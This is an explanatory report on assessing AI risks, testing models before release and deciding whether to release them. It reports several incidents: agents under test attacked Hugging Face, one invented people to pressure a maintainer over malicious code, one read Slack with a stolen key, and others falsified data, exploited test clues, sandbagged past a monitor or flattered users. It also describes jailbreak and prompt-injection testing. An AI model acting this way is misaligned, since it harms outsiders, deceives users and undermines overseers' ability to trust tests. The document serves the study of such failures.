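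Scenarios cover only the harms their writers can imagine. Sherman and Eisenberg conceded that finding them relies on experts and leaves much room for subjectivity. Some risks are also harder to describe than a wrong dose. Companies that had signed the Code were still discussing how to identify harmful-manipulation scenarios at their third meeting with the Commission, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Because scenarios can miss risks, the Code also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

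### Why the work begins before internal use

Twice in July 2026, AI models that were still in testing harmed or targeted outsiders. In both cases, the model itself took the action.

The first was the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were largely looking for answers to the test, and they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

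The main cause was a research model, running with reduced safeguards, that OpenAI never intended to release. An assessment that began only when a company planned a release would never have covered it.

OpenAI also had near misses that could have prompted a reassessment. A team noticed the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, while the leaders handling the problem did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The break-in at Hugging Face happened within days.

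The other case involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

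Anthropic already offered Mythos 5 to invited organisations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, though not in the configuration AISI tested. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters that block cyberattacks. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

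The tasks contributed to both incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. At AISI, faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. This only partly explains its behavior, because it also broke the rules in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic found a related problem in separate incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet.

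A company can ask the four questions about a test before running it. At AISI, the answers would have been an agent with a very hard task, its skill at writing code and persuasive messages, its open internet access without live monitoring, and strangers who maintain software. AISI is now adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It could have identified all three measures from that scenario and put them in place before the first run.

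### Common mistakes

A deployer can easily make the mistake of assessing only the model instead of the whole product. Even a reassuring system card from the supplier doesn't cover the pharmacy's connection to prescription records, and the misuse scenario above depends almost entirely on that connection.

Another mistake is to copy a generic list and write "low risk" beside each entry. NIST notes that risks vary with the model, the system and the use, and that companies may tailor how they measure them. A simple check is to replace the pharmacy's name with a bank's. If the document still makes sense, the pharmacy's own risks haven't been assessed.

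Companies also leave out affected people who are not in the meeting, such as children, carers, speakers of other languages and those who never use the product. The Code suggests interviews, surveys and community consultations, including on effects on vulnerable groups, but developers may choose other methods. WITNESS had wanted the assessment to include, as an integral part, a study of how a system affects people in their real surroundings.

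Outside assessors may not correct the omission later. In a joint letter about the Code's third draft (CDT, 2025), civil-society groups warned that external assessors would examine only the risks the developer had identified. If the pharmacy's list of harms didn't mention children, an assessor hired to check the list might not consider them either.

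## Testing before release and what the results can show

Once the pharmacy has written its scenarios, it can measure how often they occur. Developers use five main kinds of test: benchmarks of a model's abilities, controlled studies of whether it helps people do something dangerous, red-teaming by experts, stress tests of safeguards, and trials with ordinary users. A system can do well in several of these and still be unfit for release, as OpenAI learned in April 2025, when it began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after launch.

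OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* shows most of these tests in use. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026 alongside GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely released model. The card mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Capability benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI used four benchmarks to judge whether Astra could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. It based the threshold for each on how well human experts had done.

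| What the model had to do | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 322 questions about problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Find the errors in 108 published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Answer 60 questions about know-how that specialists rarely write down | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Answer 156 questions about errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

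Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as successes, so OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology and kept the corresponding safeguards. But a model's ability to explain why an experiment failed does not show that a novice could carry out the experiment. OpenAI also suspects that two of the four tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between recent models.

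A high score may also reflect memory of the training data. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. In one task, however, it couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one recalled from its training. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and that result is stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score on the first.

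Tests can contain mistakes too. In a protein-design task, the model had to identify which of five candidates worked without being told how many did. The number was always one, and a variable name containing "single_true" in the test environment revealed this. Some interim versions of the model detected the clue. OpenAI discovered this by reading the transcripts and retired the test. It also configured HealthBench, a test of health advice, wrongly for Astra and corrected the scores 19 days after release, so buyers comparing models before then would have used the wrong scores.

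### Getting a model to show its full ability

Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, which they call elicitation. If they do it badly, they understate the risk, because people who want to misuse the model may try harder and for longer than the testers did.

Refusals are the simplest problem. Astra's score of 63.33% on the 60 questions about unwritten know-how is equivalent to 38 correct answers, well below the 48 needed to reach the threshold. But the model declined to answer another 16 fully. Someone who got past the refusals might have obtained those answers, so OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, which counts all 16 as correct. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, leaves refused questions out when scoring its own tests, a method that would have given Astra about 86%. Two of the three methods put the model above the threshold, so a report that gave only the first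 score would have pointed to the wrong conclusion.

Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained to refuse little or nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using one to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. A helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher figure.

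Test results also depend on the time and tools a model is given. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 hacking challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts then gave Astra web access, its highest effort setting and up to 64 subordinate agents to attack a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a working attack, although the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The targets may have differed in difficulty, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone who had seen only Irregular's result could have concluded that well-protected software was safe from Astra.

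A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

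### Controlled studies of people using a model

A controlled study, often called an uplift study, tests what people can do with a model, while a benchmark tests the model alone. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, usually a harmless substitute for the dangerous one. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may also use the model. The difference in their success is an estimate of what the model adds to the tools people already have.

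Comparing how people perform with and without the model gives the most direct evidence about misuse, but it is slow and expensive, and small studies can miss a large effect. Suppose 6 of 20 people succeed with the model and 4 of 20 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −17 to +37. A company could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" from this study even if the model had more than doubled people's chances of success. Volunteers may also be less skilled or less patient than real attackers.

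Laboratory studies can also lag behind the models. For Astra, OpenAI relied on benchmarks, red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory studies. It said further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

### Red-teaming and stress tests of safeguards

In red-teaming, experts try to make a system misbehave, changing tactics as they learn. They can find problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. If they find nothing, how much that shows depends heavily on how hard they looked and what they could see.

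OpenAI hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The testers could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock prohibited help and leave the model able to do the task. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks. The company added protections against them. One part of the work used an estimated 200,000 hours of processing on A100-class chips.

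A stress test measures the safeguards by counting how many attacks get through. On one fixed set of prompts about severe biological harm, Astra refused 98.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%. The gap exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI had also used some of the same attacking software to train Astra, but half the prompts came from an attacker it had kept out of training, which makes the result more convincing.

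Test results also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. In OpenAI's test of prompt injection, where a web page or document contains hidden instructions for the AI reading it, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. The security company Gray Swan used its own set of 1,810 attacks, allowed 15 attempts per scenario, and estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time. Both figures can be right, because a 0.21% chance of success per attempt grows to about 3% over 15 independent attempts, and Gray Swan's attacks may also have been more effective. The man who wants his former wife's prescriptions can also try repeatedly, so the pharmacy should report his chance of success over many attempts.

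A system that refused everything would pass any test made up only of harmful requests, so SecureBio also tested harmless ones. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. On OpenAI's own prompts, Astra's safety scores were 99.8% for severe requests and 97.0% for those with both harmful and legitimate uses. The two organisations chose different requests and scored the answers differently, so a reader needs to know what each counted as acceptable.

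### User trials and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. This shows how the new version handles prompts that testers would not have thought of. But the test records only what the developer has chosen to count, and users may like an answer that is bad for them.

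In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the version released to the public combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

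The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. The company's safety checks focused on malicious users and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. People in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

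OpenAI also had experts spend time talking to each new model, an exercise it called "vibe checks". Some said the updated model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to look for. The company had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions, and it launched the update because the trial users had responded well.

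OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the update and to judge it. A model that had learned to please people was likely to pass, and a larger trial would have given the same result with less statistical uncertainty.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from feedback and early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could withdraw the new version because it had not published the weights.

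OpenAI then promised several changes to its launch process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Some releases get an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model and give direct feedback.
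- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

OpenAI has shown some sign of following through. For Astra, it simulated long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and counted every reply that broke its policies instead of checking only the final reply in each conversation.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

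(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
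|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer with 3,000 clean trials and a million conversations a day could therefore have 1,000 failures every day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

The pharmacy has the same problem with smaller numbers. If its two hundred invited customers have 600 conversations in a month and the pharmacist finds no dangerous answers, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 0.5%. After the full launch, with 20,000 conversations a month, that could mean up to 100 dangerous answers a month. The trial is still worth running because it would probably reveal a common failure, though it can't rule out a rare one.

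A small test can easily miss rare misbehavior, as one outside test of Astra shows. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, placed Astra in a simulated research task 10,000 times, and OpenAI reports that the model falsified data in 17 of those runs. At that rate, a batch of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of containing no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to detect the behavior in that model.

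### When the bound doesn't hold

The calculation depends on three assumptions, none of them safe: that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure.

If the pharmacy writes 30 questions and has software reword each one a hundred times, the 3,000 trials may give little more evidence than 30 would. If it tests only in English, the bound doesn't apply to the mother asking in Polish. If the grader catches only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. An attacker searches for a prompt that works instead of picking one at random, then reuses it, so a failure that is very rare in ordinary conversations can happen every time for him.

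Hard test cases can make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI built many of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are not typical of everyday use.

Replaying past tasks can bring a test closer to real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had previously given to its models, had Astra produce the next turn of each, and used another AI model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's flagged turns, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and read Slack messages with it. The monitor found no cases in its most severe category, a broader misaligned plan, which gives an upper bound of about 55 such cases per million turns. But this bound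 covers only the coding tasks of OpenAI's staff and only what the monitor can detect. OpenAI considers the exercise more informative about internal use than about the public release.

Testers can learn more from a different test of the same tendency than from rerunning the first. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted vulnerable services nearby that the models had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks on these services in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch page lists the rates as 48% and 0%.

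The UK's AISI built a different test, a full simulation in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project under an invented identity. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's result of 0% didn't hold in AISI's test. The system card warns that zero attacks in OpenAI's test doesn't prove that Astra will stay within every limit, and OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limitations six days after release.

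Events outside the tests can also change a developer's conclusion. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

### Models that recognise tests

Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will look better than its behaviour after release.

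In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it thought it was being tested in 9.6% of cases. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%. To check whether this explained Astra's good result, OpenAI removed every task in which either Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had shown such signs. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The check is useful, but it can't remove cases in which a model recognised the test without writing so.

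In Apollo's tests the rate was much higher, at 50.6% of samples when Astra worked at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given the high rate of recognition and the short time for testing.

Neither figure measures how much recognition changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment on this, using a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. Adding one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The post describes a few days' work and calls its findings very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough that other evaluators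 should repeat the experiment.

Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognizes a test, both inside the model and in its written reasoning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's tools linked this recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because without that estimate nobody can correct the other results for the effect of recognition.

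Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse in it than it would in the real world. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know whether that made it more willing to attack. If it attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then took harmful actions against real targets. So a developer can't dismiss a bad result just because the model thought it was in a test.

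When testing finds no failures, the rule of three gives a rough correction for a model's ability to recognise tests. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of 3,000 trials. Only the other 1,500 are evidence of how it will behave after release, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If it recognises all 3,000, the result gives no upper bound.

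### Testing time and the version tested

Apollo had three days to test Astra. AISI also had limited time and couldn't finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra when it works as an agent. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 lasted six months. Rare failures and difficult attacks take time to find, so readers of a test result should know how long the testers had.

The tested version may also differ from the released one. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. SecureBio measured Astra's biological abilities with the safeguard filters switched off. That is the right way to find out what the model can do, but it doesn't show what a customer could get from the product. Developers sometimes apply results from one product to another. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Claude Mythos 5 and expected Claude Fable 5 to be similar because both use the same underlying model. That is reasonable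 for the model's tendencies, but safeguard tests need to be repeated for each product.

Even an accurate description can soon go out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and its 11 June changelog entry records a change in how one set of safeguards behaves. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. A deployer should therefore ask its supplier which version the results describe and what has changed since.

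### Telling a strong test section from a weak one

Length is a poor guide, since a developer can fill a hundred pages with benchmarks that its model was certain to pass. These signs are more useful:

| What to look for | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Names only the product | Identifies the version, says which safeguards were on, and lists later changes |
| Number of trials | Gives a percentage alone | Gives the number of runs and the range of uncertainty |
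| Elicitation | Treats a refusal as proof of inability | Scores refusals separately, tries a helpful-only version, and states the tools and time allowed |
| Test cases | Uses old public questions | Adds new or unpublished cases and compares them with real use |
| Repeated attacks | Counts single attempts | Gives the chance of success over many attempts |
| Recognition of tests | Doesn't mention it | Reports how often it happened and how much it changed behaviour |
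| Hands-on testing | Reports only scores | Includes testers' doubts and explains what the developer did about them |

For a reader with only ten minutes, the bad results are the most useful. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in one set of agent tests. A pharmacy that read this would know to test first whether its own product refuses such requests.

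## Judging the remaining risk and deciding whether to release

To decide whether to release a product, a company needs an acceptance criterion as well as test results. The pharmacy's month-long trial could not rule out a rate of dangerous answers as high as 0.5%, and the pharmacy needs a criterion to judge whether that rate is too high.

### Five rules for deciding

Most developers of advanced models start from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require certain safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards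 before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

The main attraction of capability thresholds is that a developer can test for a capability before anybody is hurt and plan the safeguards in advance. But thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic has one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and it revised the definition in both April and July 2026. The company concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Capability thresholds are also of little help to the pharmacy, whose chatbot is more likely to hurt someone by working badly.

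A numerical limit avoids some of this by stating how often a harm may happen. In aircraft design, for example, a failure that would destroy the plane should be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Numbers let people compare two options and see the assumptions behind a decision. But aviation has decades of accident records, and nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks, so a developer's number may be little more than a guess.

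A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain has required one from operators of offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. According to OpenAI, an argument about misuse could rest on the claim that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitors catch abusers before they do unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. The pharmacy could argue that its chatbot can't reveal another customer's prescriptions because the software gives it access only to the record of the person logged in. A sceptic then knows to attack the login and the permissions.

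A safety case suits new technology because the developer doesn't need a ready-made list of controls. But it also lets the developer pick the evidence, so it isn't worth much unless someone trying to find flaws has examined it. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of a good assessment may differ greatly from another's.

Some developers also weigh the risk against the benefits. Anthropic's risk reports, published every three to six months, must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Withholding a system does deprive people of its benefits. A model that finds security flaws can help the people who repair them, and a mother whose child has a fever at night may do better with the chatbot than by guessing. But Anthropic estimates the benefits itself and has a financial interest in a high estimate. The people who benefit are also often not the ones at risk. For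 example, the pharmacy's shorter queues do nothing for a woman whose former husband reads her prescriptions.

Under the last rule, developers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of the tools people already have. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, withholding a new one may protect nobody. But every developer can use the others' releases to justify its own. If five companies in turn each release a model that raises the risk by 20%, and each calls its increase small, the risk ends up at 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times its starting level. OpenAI guards against this in its threshold for biological weapons by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, so AI releases since then don't raise the baseline.

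### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer decides that it will accept at most 0.01 serious incidents a year from a model, or one a century. It expects 200 attempts a year to misuse the model. It estimates that 1% of attempts will get past the safeguards and that 1% of those will then cause the harm:

200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02 incidents a year

That is one every 50 years, twice the limit, so the developer doesn't release the model to everyone. It considers giving access only to organisations it has vetted, and expects the number of attempts to fall to 20:

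20 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.002 incidents a year

That is one every 500 years, so the model passes, but the margin is no longer comfortable once the developer accounts for a possible tenfold error in its estimate in either direction.

| | General access | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| If the true risk is ten times lower | 0.002 (passes) | 0.0002 (passes) |
| Central estimate | 0.02 (fails) | 0.002 (passes) |
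| If the true risk is ten times higher | 0.2 (fails) | 0.02 (fails) |

Under general access, the risk would be within the limit only if the developer's estimate was too high. Under vetted access, the risk could still be twice the limit. To stay within the limit even at the top of the range, the developer must bring the central estimate down to 0.001, for instance by halving the share of attempts that get through.

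The three inputs differ in how uncertain they are. Testers can measure the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. By the rule of three, 300 independent attacks without a success would support an upper bound of 1%, and 600 would support 0.5%, provided that real attackers are no better than the testers. The number of attempts has to be forecast, and vetting might remove the amateurs but leave one skilled insider. The chance that a successful misuser causes a disaster is the hardest to estimate because nobody can test it by experiment, and a tenfold range may be too narrow.

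A limit for one developer also does little to restrict the total risk, which depends on how many developers release models. If ten companies each release a model at exactly 0.01 incidents a year, the public faces 0.1 a year, or one a decade on average.

The pharmacy can use the same method with better data, because its harms are smaller and more frequent. After the full launch, its chatbot would give 100 dangerous answers a month at the upper bound. If one in fifty customers who received such an answer acted on it without checking, two people a month would take a dangerous dose. The pharmacy can't launch on that evidence, even without a precise limit.

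### The acceptance step in the EU's Code

Commitment 4 of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers that sign the code to set written acceptance criteria for systemic risks, determine whether the risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model.

For each systemic risk, the developer defines tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level, so that the developer has described a worse level in advance. The developer may use other criteria where tiers don't fit, but not for the four compulsory risks. The developer then judges each risk separately and all of them together, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that failed to reveal the model's full ability and for safeguards that people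 might get round. In the worked example, a tenfold margin would rule out vetted access.

If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must take the necessary measures from a list that includes keeping the model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it and recalling it. The signatory must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

As written, this duty to withhold is stronger than any in California's or New York's law, but the Code doesn't define an unacceptable level of risk. The developer sets that level and then judges whether the model's risk exceeds it. The AI Office can challenge the developer's reasoning afterwards.

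OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both the Code and SB 53, shows how much discretion this leaves. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and it treats a model as having reached a tier when it can't rule that out. That is a sensible margin, but OpenAI doesn't state which combinations of tier and safeguards would be unacceptable. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory", which is hard to reconcile with the Code's inclusion of manipulation among the four compulsory risks.

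### Who decides at three developers

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They must share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must also approve the decision. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report without redactions, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading.

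Anthropic's policy requires it to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could take over or dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own precautions are worse than theirs. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to release is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but the policy leaves that decision to the company.

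At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's rule on withholding is firmer than Anthropic's. The company will not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, though what counts as sufficient is a matter of judgement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

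OpenAI may also lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then conclude that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition limits how far standards can fall in one step, but they could fall further if a third company applied the same rule to OpenAI.

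The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, uses safety cases and thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches a level relevant to misuse, the company's governance bodies review the safety case before an external launch. Google has written that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

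| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version described | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the trust | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Must it withhold? | In two narrow situations | Yes, until it judges the safeguards sufficient | Until the governance body accepts the safety case |
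| Weaker safeguards if a rival releases first? | It can count rivals' risks in its favour, if it explains this and the board and trust approve | Yes, on stated conditions | It reserves some room |

These documents are voluntary, but the law can make parts of them binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its official framework under California's SB 53, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, so breaking that commitment would break the law. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document, so breaching its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't automatically be illegal.

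### How promises to pause have changed since 2023

Anthropic made the best-known promise in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version of the policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the promise covered deployment as well as development. In December, OpenAI (2023) adopted a first framework that also limited development and deployment based on a model's level of risk.

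Anthropic loosened some details over the next two years. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, and in May 2025 it stopped requiring its main security standard to protect models from sophisticated insiders. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes its central public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

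In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this as a general commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow the second list alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before circumstances forced it to choose. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

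OpenAI had promised in its framework to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

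That day, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI described work on securing its research environments, monitoring its models' reasoning and improving alignment. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later it released Astra to the public with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

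Twenty-seven days passed between the first warning and general release. The threshold led OpenAI to tell the public early and to add protections. But OpenAI also set the threshold, judged whether the safeguards were good enough, and was revising the rules while it did so.

### Choices short of refusal

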